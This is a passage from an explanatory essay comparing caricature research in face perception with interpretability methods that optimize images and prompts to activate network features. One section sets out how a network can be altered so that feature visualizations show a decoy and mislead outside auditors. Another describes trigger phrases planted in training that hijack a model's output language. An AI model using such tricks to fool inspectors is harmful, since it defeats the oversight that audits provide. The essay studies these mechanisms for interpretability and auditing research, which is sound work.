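The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the differences in time were. The times come only from correct answers, so each student's time for one kind of drawing is based on about two faces. That is not much data, though the gap between caricatures and anticaricatures is very large.

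The students then ranked seven versions of each face, spaced 25 points apart from a 75 percent anticaricature to a 75 percent caricature. The versions they chose as the best likeness were exaggerated by about 16 percent on average. That average falls between two versions they saw, the accurate drawing and the 25 percent caricature, which got about equally good ratings. The best degree of exaggeration therefore depends on the task, since an exaggeration of 50 percent made naming faster but a much smaller one gave the best likeness.

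The advantage disappeared when people didn't know the face. Twenty undergraduates compared the drawings with photographs of strangers, either side by side or from memory a moment later. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated accurate drawings 4.12 on average, 25 percent anticaricatures 3.75, and 25 percent caricatures 3.29.

With photographs, the effect is much weaker. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures*, distorted photographs of seven famous people and estimated that an exaggeration of only 4.4 percent gave the best likeness. Itz, Schweinberger and Kaufmann (2016), in *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions*, asked 31 people to decide whether faces were familiar. For famous faces, the average response took 656 milliseconds with the accurate shape, and 648, 660 and 651 milliseconds when the shape was exaggerated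 by 15, 30 and 45 percent. Exaggeration helped only with unfamiliar faces, where it raised accuracy from 97.7 percent to at most 98.4 percent.

In the earlier work that Itz and colleagues review, exaggerating the shape of a photographed face improved accuracy only when people saw it for 33 milliseconds. Some studies found that people prefer a slight anticaricature as the best likeness. Lee and Perrett, who ran the experiment with brief exposures, argue that exaggeration helps when information is missing or time is short. That fits the line drawings, which had no color or shading and which the students could name only about a third of the time. Most of these studies changed only shape, but *Enhancing socio-emotional communication and quality of life in young cochlear implant recipients* reports that exaggerating texture helps people recognize recently learned faces more than exaggerating shape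 does.

### An average face or a collection of examples

Most explanations of why people can recognize a face from a distorted picture use a face space, which Valentine (1991) set out in *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*. Each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces differ. In one version of the theory, the brain codes a face by its direction and distance from an average face. In the other, it stores no average and compares each new face with the individual faces it remembers.

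If the brain compares faces to an average, it is easy to explain why caricatures remain recognizable. Since c − m = k(f − m), a caricature lies in the same direction from the average as the original face, only further out. Two people's caricatures, made with the same average, are also k times as far apart as their real faces, which makes them harder to confuse.

Stored examples can produce the same advantage, even if every memory is accurate. Suppose faces differ along one dimension, with the average face at 0, the target person at 2 and another person at 1. An image at position x activates the memory of a face at position p with strength exp(−(x − p)²/2).

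| Image | Target's memory | Other person's memory | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent anticaricature | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.61 | 62% |
| 25 percent caricature | 0.88 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 50 percent caricature | 0.61 | 0.14 | 82% |
| 100 percent caricature | 0.14 | 0.01 | 92% |

The caricatures match the target less well than the accurate image does, but their match to the other person drops much more. If recognition depends on the target's share of the total activation, exaggeration helps. If recognition also requires some minimum activation, a large exaggeration will fail because it no longer resembles anyone.

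Rhodes and colleagues considered this kind of explanation but leaned toward the idea that memory itself exaggerates familiar faces. They argued that if memories were accurate, caricatures should be effective for strangers' faces as well. The later results with photographs count against exaggerated memories, because people who remembered a face as a caricature should also prefer a caricatured photograph of it.

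The average-based and example-based theories mostly predict the same behavior, but experiments on aftereffects can help separate them. In an aftereffect, looking at one face for a while makes other faces seem to shift in the opposite direction. If the brain had many narrowly tuned channels and no average, a very extreme face should have little effect on how ordinary faces look, because it would tire channels that ordinary faces hardly use. *Coding Facial Identity* (Jeffery, Burton and colleagues, 2016) found instead that the aftereffect grew sharply and then leveled off as the first face became more extreme. A further experiment suggested that one channel responds specifically to the average.

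Recordings from monkeys provide a more direct test. Giese and Leopold (2005), in *Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces*, built a model of each theory and compared both with recordings from 157 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. In the example-based model, a neuron's response falls off with distance from one remembered face, as in the table above. In the simplest average-based model, the response to a face u is proportional to

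‖u − m‖ + (u − m)·n

where n is the neuron's preferred direction. This keeps growing as a face in that direction moves away from the average.

| | Recorded neurons | Average-based model | Example-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rises with exaggeration | 78% | 76% | 29% |
| Highest or lowest response at an intermediate level | 19% | 26% | 37% |

The average-based model predicted 63 percent of the variance in these responses, while the other model's errors were larger than the variation it was supposed to explain. When the faces instead changed from one person toward another at a roughly constant distance from the average, the two models predicted 64 and 62 percent of the variance in the average responses. Changing the degree of exaggeration therefore distinguished between the two theories in a way that ordinary differences between people did not.

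That result is an argument for using exaggerated inputs, but it doesn't rule out every code based on stored examples. Giese and Leopold note that coding relative to an average is mathematically equivalent to storing exaggerated examples. Their comparison is therefore evidence only against a code made of accurate examples, and in particular against their version with 49 remembered faces.

### Neurons that prefer impossible faces

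Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from another part of the monkey face system, the middle face patch. They showed cartoon faces that varied along 19 dimensions, such as face width and iris size, with 11 values for each. Of 272 neurons, 90 percent responded to at least one dimension, and those neurons responded to 2.8 dimensions on average.

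Of the significant response curves, 62 percent peaked at one end of the range, compared with the 18 percent expected if the peaks had fallen evenly over the 11 values. Two thirds of the curves that peaked at one end had their minimum at the other. At the ends of the range, the eyes could almost merge into one or touch the edges of the face, and the most extreme face shapes were outside those of any living primate.

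A neuron that responds most strongly when a face's eyes nearly merge is measuring the distance between them, not detecting one-eyed faces. A middling response carries as much information about that distance as a strong one. The extreme face correctly shows which way the response increases, but it is a poor description of what the neuron usually responds to. An exaggerated trigger might be misleading in the same way.

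Freiwald and colleagues also explain that even the single best image can't show whether a neuron's response depends on the shape of a part or only on its presence. They found both kinds of dependence. When they removed the rest of the face and varied a single feature, 14 of 49 neurons no longer responded to its changes. The others mostly kept the shape of their response curves, but the curves were about twice as steep when the whole face was present.

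A single neuron's response also doesn't identify a face. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston, 2023) summarizes recordings showing that some face neurons respond in proportion to one combination of shape and texture and do not respond to changes at right angles to it. Many very different faces therefore produce the same response in such a neuron, so an image optimized for it could look like anyone. Only the pattern across neurons distinguishes these faces.

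The neurons' responses also change within a fraction of a second. According to the same summary, their activity at first rises steadily from one end of a dimension to the other. About 100 milliseconds later, their response to the average face drops, so faces on either side of the average produce more activity than it does. *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning* found this suppression in three face patches. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a newer study in which face neurons first respond to objects in general and then switch to specific facial features. This part of the comparison doesn't apply to a language model feature, which has only one activation for a given token in a given text.

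Strange inputs can still reveal things that ordinary ones don't. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues showed monkeys hundreds of objects and found that responses to non-faces added information about the neurons' tuning that responses to real faces hadn't provided. However, they used graded responses to many different images, which is very different from finding the one image with the highest response.

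### Caricatures in face-recognition networks

Artificial networks show something like the caricature effect, even when trained on ordinary photographs. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) tested two networks that turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers. They made the test pictures from laser scans of 140 heads, with five viewpoints, two kinds of lighting and five strengths of identity from 25 to 125 percent, where 100 percent is the person's real face.

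The similarity of two pictures is the cosine between the networks' lists for them. Each score below is the probability that two pictures of one person are more similar than two pictures of different people of the same sex, so 0.5 is chance.

| Strength of identity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 |
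| 125% | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Most of the gain came before the faces reached their normal strength. Beyond that point, network A had no room to improve, and network B improved by only 0.002. The caricatures still changed the underlying similarities by making different people's pictures less alike, while pictures of the same person stayed about as similar as before. For network A, a 25 percent caricature was also nearly equivalent to the real face, so the exaggeration preserved identity at least up to that degree.

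These networks learned to tell people apart, and moving a face away from the average makes it easier to distinguish from others, so it isn't surprising that they handle caricatures well. But they don't closely match the monkey's face system. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* compared network units with middle face patch neurons on the same kind of cartoon faces and found that units in the upper layers had very different patterns of tuning.

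### What makes an exaggeration informative

A caricature is informative because we know the average it departs from, it exaggerates the differences that distinguish the individual, and the exaggeration is moderate. An optimized text usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions, and often all three.

Most text optimizers have no average in their objective. EPO, for example, never compares the prompt to a reference passage. A researcher could supply a reference by averaging the model's internal states over a set of passages, but the choice of passages would affect what gets exaggerated. A caricature of an employment contract would mainly exaggerate its legal style if the average came from English text in general, but would exaggerate whatever is unusual about that contract if the average came from other contracts. Rhodes and colleagues had a similar choice and used separate averages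 for men and women.

The difference in direction is more serious. Suppose a passage differs from the average by 2 units in its use of examples, 3 in legal style and 1 in Spanish vocabulary.

| | Examples | Legal style | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Caricature with k = 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Possible trigger for examples | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The caricature and the trigger increase the first quantity by the same amount, but only the caricature keeps all the proportions. Its cosine with the passage, measured from the average, is therefore 1, while the trigger's is 0.53. The activation alone doesn't show which of the two kept the passage's identity.

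*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) compares images optimized for neural networks with superstimuli and caricatures. In one example, the Deep Dream method, which maximizes the activity of a whole layer of a network, turned a picture of meatballs into dog heads with fairly subtle changes. The result resembles a caricature in using little visual information to evoke something recognizable. It is not a caricature of meatballs as defined here, because it doesn't exaggerate what distinguishes these meatballs from other food.

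For a single feature, however, a trigger may only need to preserve the property that the feature supposedly tracks, rather than everything about a passage. Some triggers do this fairly well. Any reader can see that "i.e. for example" exaggerates the way writers introduce an example. If a string of punctuation and word fragments with no recognizable example phrase triggered the same neuron, it would preserve only the neuron's response.

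An activation ratio of 1.2 understates how much a trigger caricatures a feature's usual input, because the ratio compares the trigger with the strongest natural passage rather than a typical one. If a feature's typical activation is 2 and its dataset maximum is 10, a trigger with a ratio of 1.2 has an activation of 12, six times the typical value.

Large exaggerations can also engage different brain areas. Elson and colleagues asked people to move a slider until a face stopped looking natural, and then scanned nine volunteers as they looked at faces on both sides of that boundary. As the faces became more extreme, the response grew in areas that respond more strongly to objects, while areas that respond more strongly to faces showed no consistent change in average response. This doesn't contradict the recordings from single neurons, since some neurons respond more toward an extreme and others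 respond less, and these changes can cancel in an average. The sample was small, but the slider is a good idea because it measures a boundary that researchers would otherwise have to assume.

### A graded series from a passage to a trigger

The same approach could test whether a trigger is more like a caricature or a supernormal stimulus, by measuring how the feature responds to a series of texts that starts with a natural passage and ends with the trigger. The prompts on EPO's frontier can't be assumed to form such a series, because they are the highest-scoring prompts for different fluency weights and need not be versions of one text.

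Text can't change as smoothly as a face, but if the prompts are short, the model can process every mixture of the passage and the trigger. If each has 12 tokens, taking each position's token from one or the other gives 2¹² = 4,096 mixtures, far fewer than EPO tries in one search. Freiwald and colleagues did the same with cartoon faces, recording neurons' responses to all 128 combinations of seven parts. The presence or absence of individual parts explained 52 percent of the variation in the responses, and pairs of parts explained another 18 percent.

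The test could go as follows:

1. Choose a natural passage on which the feature has a typical activation, and a trigger of the same length.
2. Measure the activation and cross-entropy of every mixture, and group the mixtures by how many tokens come from the trigger.
3. Show a sample from each group to readers who don't know the activations. Ask whether the text still has the property in the feature's label, and whether a person might have written it.
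4. Extend the series in the other direction by replacing the passage's cues with neutral words, as in an anticaricature.
5. Repeat all this with other passages, and with triggers for unrelated features as a control for strangeness.

If the activation rises steadily from the weakened passage through the natural one to the trigger, and readers still see the property throughout, then the trigger exaggerates the ordinary response. If the activation jumps only after the text has stopped looking natural, or keeps rising after readers no longer see the property, then the trigger produces the response without preserving the identity. This comparison would also distinguish the two detectors with the same best input, because detector A's activation rises as each of the three phrases is added, while detector B's stays at 0 until the last.

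A dip in the middle would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the passage and the trigger activate the feature for unrelated reasons, as one would expect of a polysemantic feature. But mixing two texts also tends to produce broken sentences, which may activate the feature less simply because they are broken. Mixing two natural passages that activate the feature for the same reason would show how large a dip to expect from broken text. Only a clearly deeper dip would suggest that the trigger activates the feature for a different reason than the passage does.

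One could also exaggerate the model's internal state instead of the text. If z is the state on a natural passage and μ is the average state, the caricature is μ + k(z − μ), and an optimizer or a trained generator could search for text that produces it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored only the cosine after subtracting the average, which would not be enough here because every positive k gives the same cosine. The search would also have to match the distance from μ, and there might be no text that produces the more exaggerated states.

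## Whether a trigger works through the same internal path as natural text

Two texts can give a feature the same activation through different calculations, because a feature adds up contributions from many units in earlier layers and many combinations produce the same total. We can therefore use a trigger to explain how a feature behaves on natural text only if the trigger activates the feature through roughly the same units as natural text does. Otherwise, particular tokens in the trigger still activate the feature, but there is little reason to expect ordinary passages to activate it in a similar way.

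A tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates how a second path can exist without natural input ever using it. For an input x, its three hidden units and its output are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃, since h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is dormant. Suppose researchers test which part of the hidden state matters by copying that part from a run on one input into a run on another. If the inputs differ by 4, the hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4). Copying only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds (2, 2, 0), and the output changes by 2 × 2 = 4, the same change that copying h₃ would produce. The test seems to find a direction that carries the input, but the copy changes the output only by activating the dormant unit. In a large model, a strange string of tokens might likewise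 activate a unit that stays at zero on all natural text.

Even two natural passages don't activate exactly the same units. A passage with "i.e." and one with "for example" may activate the "example" neuron through partly different paths. Any test therefore needs to check whether a trigger's path differs from natural paths more than natural paths differ from each other.

### Networks altered to give a unit two paths

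Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a second path into an image-recognition network on purpose. The network, Inception-V1, has a last layer with one unit for each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Take F, the unit for feathers, and D, a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image made by optimization, and then added three units:

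B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image to activate it produces a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues could make a unit's synthetic image show another unit's class or any picture, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Their method uses a classifier to distinguish synthetic images from photographs. The classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time, even though its synthetic images included intermediate stages of the optimization. Its task is easy because the optimization starts from noise and never produces anything like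 a photograph.

Their other method needs no classifier. In a different network, ResNet-50, they added a term to the output of each of the 512 units in one layer. They call the added units that compute this term silent, because a negative constant keeps it at zero for photographs. Optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, and once the activation passes the natural range, the added term switches on and steers the rest of the optimization. Optimizing an image for any of the 512 units then produced nearly the same result, while the network's accuracy did not change.

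Silent units are especially relevant to triggers with an activation ratio above 1, since they act only beyond the dataset maximum. An optimizer that stopped at that maximum might never set them off. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but expect that someone who knew about the stopping rule could design a different trick. Silent units also depend on a gap between synthetic and natural activations. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, the gap was smaller, and some photographs activated units more strongly than the synthetic images did. The researchers had to let the extra term switch on for about the top 1 percent of natural activations, and accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.8 percent.

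Both methods require someone to alter the network, so they prove that separate paths are possible but not that ordinary training produces them. They matter more for audits, because a developer who controls the model could use them to mislead an outside inspector who relies on optimized inputs.

### The path test in an unaltered network

To look for separate paths in a normal network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that different images produce in each layer of Inception-V1. They measured the rank correlation between three kinds of pairs: photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and a synthetic image with a photograph of the class it was optimized for. If the average correlations are r_same, r_different and r_synthetic, the score for a layer is

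(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of pizzas or airplanes as to photographs of cats. The score rose in the last third, but this is weak evidence of a shared path. The optimizer was maximizing a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it had to contain something that activates that unit, whichever path produced it.

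Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the low scores. After a reviewer raised this explanation, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only kinds of object absent from ImageNet. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than synthetic images and photographs were, except in the last few layers. The synthetic images may, however, be more unfamiliar than either collection.

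The test covered ten classes, one network, one optimization method and only units in the last layer. The researchers chose that layer because they know what each unit there should respond to. But a path to the last layer passes through the whole network, so a trigger's path can differ from a natural image's path in more places than it could for a unit near the input. The scores might be higher for earlier units.

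Correlation is also an imperfect measure of whether two inputs use the same path. The correlations compare activations position by position, over as many as 802,816 values in the largest layer. Optimized images often repeat a pattern all over the frame, whereas a photograph usually has one animal in one place, so some of the difference may be due to layout. The correlation also counts every unit equally, even if the unit under study takes no input from most of them. Suppose it takes input from only 10 of 1,000 units. If a trigger and a natural input agreed on those 10 and differed on the other 990, their correlation would be near zero even though they use the same path. The correlation would be high if they differed only on those 10, even though the paths would then be different.

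Geirhos and colleagues describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a synthetic image. They are right that it isn't sufficient, because if a unit detects grass and the synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image will score well but suggest the wrong label. But the example of the 10 units suggests that a good score isn't strictly necessary either. A score near zero throughout most of the network is a good reason for suspicion, and one would then have to look at the units that contribute.

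### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much we can infer from optimized inputs alone. It concerns whether we can predict a function's value on some other input if we know its maximum and minimum values and the inputs that produce them.

Consider inputs between 0 and 1 and a unit whose activation is 0 at one end and 10 at the other.

| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
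|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Late rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

All three functions fit what we know. But at 0.5 the early and late functions differ by 10, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. Always guessing 5 is never wrong by more than 5, and we can do that without knowing which inputs are best and worst. The theorem generalizes this. For any such function and any method of prediction, there is a function with the same extremes for which the method's largest error is at least half the range. This holds for neural networks, and it holds even if we know that the function never decreases.

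If we know that the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, we can rule out the early rise but not the other two. Those two differ by 5 at the midpoint, so the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter. The values at the extremes determine the whole function only in very simple cases, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

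The two detectors that share a best input but need different numbers of phrases illustrate the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their proof also applies to the most activating natural images, since two functions can agree on the top five or ten inputs and differ everywhere else. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a feature's top examples to triggers. The remedy in both cases is to measure weak and moderate activations as well.

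The theorem is limited as a description of real networks. It shows that a misleading function exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. The researchers reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often this happens. The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only the two extremes. But EPO measures tens of thousands of prompts while searching for a trigger, and someone who keeps those measurements knows much more about the feature than its maximum.

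Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining optimized images with natural examples, and using the optimized images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. Even for suggesting hypotheses, the image with the highest activation may not be the best guide. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, repeated optimizations for a face-selective brain area all gave face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response.

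### Keeping the optimizer close to natural activations

If optimized images fail the path test because nothing holds them to the natural path, one remedy is to add something to the objective that does. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

f(x) − λ ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where f is the activation under study, g(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ sets how strongly to penalize departures from the photograph.

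With a suitable λ, the images followed the natural path for their class, and on average they resembled natural images of the class more than those images resembled one another. With λ at zero, they drifted toward the results of ordinary optimization, so starting from a photograph is not enough by itself to keep an image on the natural path.

An artificial image that caricatures a class, exaggerating what its photographs have in common, could be closer to those photographs than they are to each other. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each photograph's activations reflects what its class has in common, and the rest is peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs of the same class then have a correlation of 0.25. If accentuation doubles the common part of one and leaves the rest alone, its correlation with the other rises to 0.38.

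This is a good reply to the claim that optimized images can't follow natural paths, although the penalty guarantees some of the similarity by keeping early-layer activations close to those for a photograph. The images can still be misinterpreted. When the researchers accentuated the school-bus unit in a picture of an iguana, the picture changed substantially, even though the original had inhibited that unit. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore add a map of which parts of the original image contributed to the activation.

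*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image until its internal activations have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. For a neuron inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most, and each activation is weighted by its estimated relevance to that neuron. This weighting prevents background grass from affecting the result just because it often appears beside the animal that the neuron detects.

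The images are much easier to recognize. A separate vision model identified the intended class for 66.6 percent of the images made for ResNet-50, compared with 6.7 percent for a standard optimization method and 69.1 percent for real photographs. But the images get their natural statistics from the reference photographs they are made to match. If those photographs lack something that activates the neuron, the optimized image will probably lack it too, and finding such things was one of the main reasons to optimize.

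Görgün and colleagues also found that the standard method's images usually activated neurons inside ResNet-50 less strongly than the 50 photographs that activated them most. The large gap between synthetic and natural activations that silent units depend on is therefore not universal.

A third study, *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), started from a white canvas and added sparse marks until a vision model represented the image much as it represented a chosen target. It then gradually blended each result into a real picture of the target. The similarity to the target often dropped sharply before recovering, which suggests that the marks are not a faint version of the real object. As with mixtures of a passage and a trigger, the test still needs blends of two natural inputs for comparison.

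### Optimized prompts in language models

For text, the closest experiments use prompts optimized for a model's output rather than for a single feature. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested two of Meta's OPT models on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to, comparing human-written prompts with five-token prompts from AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search similar to GCG. AutoPrompt's prompts look like nonsense, but in the larger model they produced the right answer 46 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the human-written ones.

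The two kinds of prompt activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, overlap ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. These figures also cover a third kind of prompt, made of numerical vectors that don't correspond to any tokens.

In the larger model, two human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.13 when one prompt was human and the other came from AutoPrompt. The model can evidently produce the same answer from quite different internal states. The separate path depends on training, because AutoPrompt almost never found a working prompt for randomly initialized copies of the model.

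Part of the difference in overlap may arise because human prompts for one question are near-paraphrases, and the words they share would activate some of the same units. The difference also seemed smaller in the larger of the two models, which had only 1.3 billion parameters.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small one that they trained on children's stories. For each natural prompt p*, they used GCG to find a prompt p after which the model would continue in the same way. They sampled n continuations d₁, …, dₙ of the natural prompt and minimized

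(1/n) Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

This is an estimate of how much the two prompts differ in their effect on the output, where zero means the effects are equivalent. The optimized counterpart of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles".

The optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones in both models whose training data the researchers could check. In every layer, simple classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, using a few dimensions of the internal state. This does not yet show that the model processes them differently. The classifiers used the state at the last token, and many optimized prompts end in odd clusters of punctuation, so the classification may partly reflect those endings.

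Melamed and colleagues therefore set the dimensions that best distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones to zero, and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. If optimized prompts relied on a separate path, this should have changed their predictions more. In most layers, it changed predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, and much more than zeroing random dimensions did. The model apparently depends on these dimensions for natural prompts too.

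This is better evidence about paths than the classifiers' accuracy, but setting a dimension to zero may damage the state so badly that the model would do worse on any prompt, whatever its path. Replacing the values with those from another prompt of the same kind would be a less damaging test.

They also translated the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts started out similar, grew apart in the middle layers and came together sharply in the last few. As in Inception-V1, the agreement at the end is expected, because the optimizer selected prompts for producing the same output.

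That objective limits what the experiment can show about triggers. It doesn't push any particular feature beyond its natural range, and a model might produce the same output whether or not a given feature is active. A trigger, by contrast, can change the output completely as long as it activates its feature. If the feature is in a middle layer, the path to it also ends at that layer, so differences in later layers are irrelevant. The experiments show that strange and natural text can lead to the same result through different internal states, but not whether they activate the same feature through different units.

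### Planted phrases and shared attention heads

Phrases that developers planted in a model's training data allow a more direct comparison of paths. Security researchers also call these phrases triggers, although they were not found by optimization. The Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, learned during training to switch from English to French or German after certain sequences of three Latin words. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same components to process such a phrase as it does for an ordinary French or German context.

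They examined attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that natural text uses, they repeated this with English contexts, replacing the head's output with its average output from French or German contexts.

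Depending on the model and language, the planted phrase and natural text shared three to six of their ten most important heads, which would almost never happen by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. Natural contexts in two different languages shared only five to eight, so the planted phrase came fairly close to the overlap expected within natural text. Disabling the shared heads harmed German continuations both after the planted phrase and in natural text. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that French was a default.

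The model detected the planted phrase within the first quarter of its layers, and the heads that control the output language handled the later steps. The path therefore starts differently from that of natural text but ends in the same components. Optimized triggers might often work this way too, because their unusual tokens may still reach a feature through components that natural text uses. However, the Gaperon models were trained to connect the Latin phrase to French, and using the existing heads was probably the easiest way to do that, whereas no such training connects an optimized trigger to its feature.

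### Tracing the path to one feature

To find out whether a particular trigger uses the natural path, one can look only at the units that contribute to its feature. If a neuron computes

f = ReLU(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

then unit i contributes wᵢhᵢ to the sum, and units that the neuron ignores contribute nothing. Here are some possible contributions to the "example" neuron, with b = 0:

| Text | Unit for "for example" | Unit for "i.e." | Unit inactive on natural text | Activation |
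|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural passage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second natural passage | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stacked trigger | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Odd trigger | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Both triggers activate the feature equally, but the first does so entirely through units that natural text uses, while only an eighth of the second's activation comes through such units. The two natural passages have no active units in common, so comparing a trigger with just one passage could make a natural path look foreign. The comparison would need many passages, including some with weak activations. It would also have to cover earlier layers, because a planted phrase or a trigger might reach the "for example" unit itself by an unusual route.

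A causal check would replace the third unit's value with the value it takes on natural text. The odd trigger's activation would fall from 8 to 1, and the stacked trigger's would stay at 8. The researcher should use natural text or the units' contributions to choose which units to replace, and not let an optimizer search for the replacement with the largest effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why that matters. They studied methods that learn which part of a model's internal state to copy from one input to another. If one splits the state into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

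effect of the whole state = effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied a learned direction of the final internal state from one movie review to another with the opposite sentiment. This moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did, so the rest of the state must shift the answer back by about twice the natural effect. At some places inside the models, learned directions had effects even though copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective to target the natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

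The same change could make triggers easier to compare with natural text. An optimizer could minimize (f(x) − a)², where a is an activation that the feature often has in ordinary passages, instead of maximizing f(x). The resulting trigger would stay out of the range where silent units operate, and its contributions could be compared with those of passages that have the same activation. The trigger might still reach that activation by an unusual path, but a difference in strength could not explain the difference in path.

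## Whether the strongest responses predict the ordinary ones

Even a trigger that reaches its feature by the same path as natural text can lead someone to describe the feature wrongly. The most direct check on a description is to use it to predict activations on natural text that nobody looked at while writing it. If f(x) is the feature's activation on a passage x, and g(x) is the activation the description leads us to expect, the error is

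average of (f(x) − g(x))² over held-out natural passages

Triggers almost never appear among such passages, so a description gains nothing by fitting the trigger itself. Seeing a trigger is useful only if it leads to a better g. The same applies to a feature's top examples, which are natural but make up a tiny fraction of the text.

The most direct tests used image networks, and the best known of these are about five years old. Experiments on text are more recent.

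### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of units in Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs that produced extreme activations.

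Ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent of the time with photographs. Without references they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the synthetic images helped a great deal. But the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People who saw them were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster.

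A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 91 percent versus 72 percent. With only one strongly activating reference image, the scores were 73 and 65 percent. Experts did no better than lay participants, and choosing units that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference.

People had to choose between photographs from the very top and bottom of each unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues used these extremes to find the best performance the references could support, but this also meant that people could do well with only a weak grasp of the unit.

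To see how weak, suppose that activations follow a bell curve and that a person's guesses have a correlation of r with them. If one photograph lies z standard deviations above the average and the other z below, the person chooses correctly with probability

Φ(√2 · z · r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The two correlations in the table reproduce the scores of 92 and 82 percent for photographs four standard deviations from the average, which is about as extreme as the top photograph in 30,000.

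| Source of the two photographs | Correct if r = 0.24 | Correct if r = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard deviations above and below average | 92% | 82% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 79% | 70% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 72% | 65% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 64% | 59% |
| Two random photographs | 58% | 55% |

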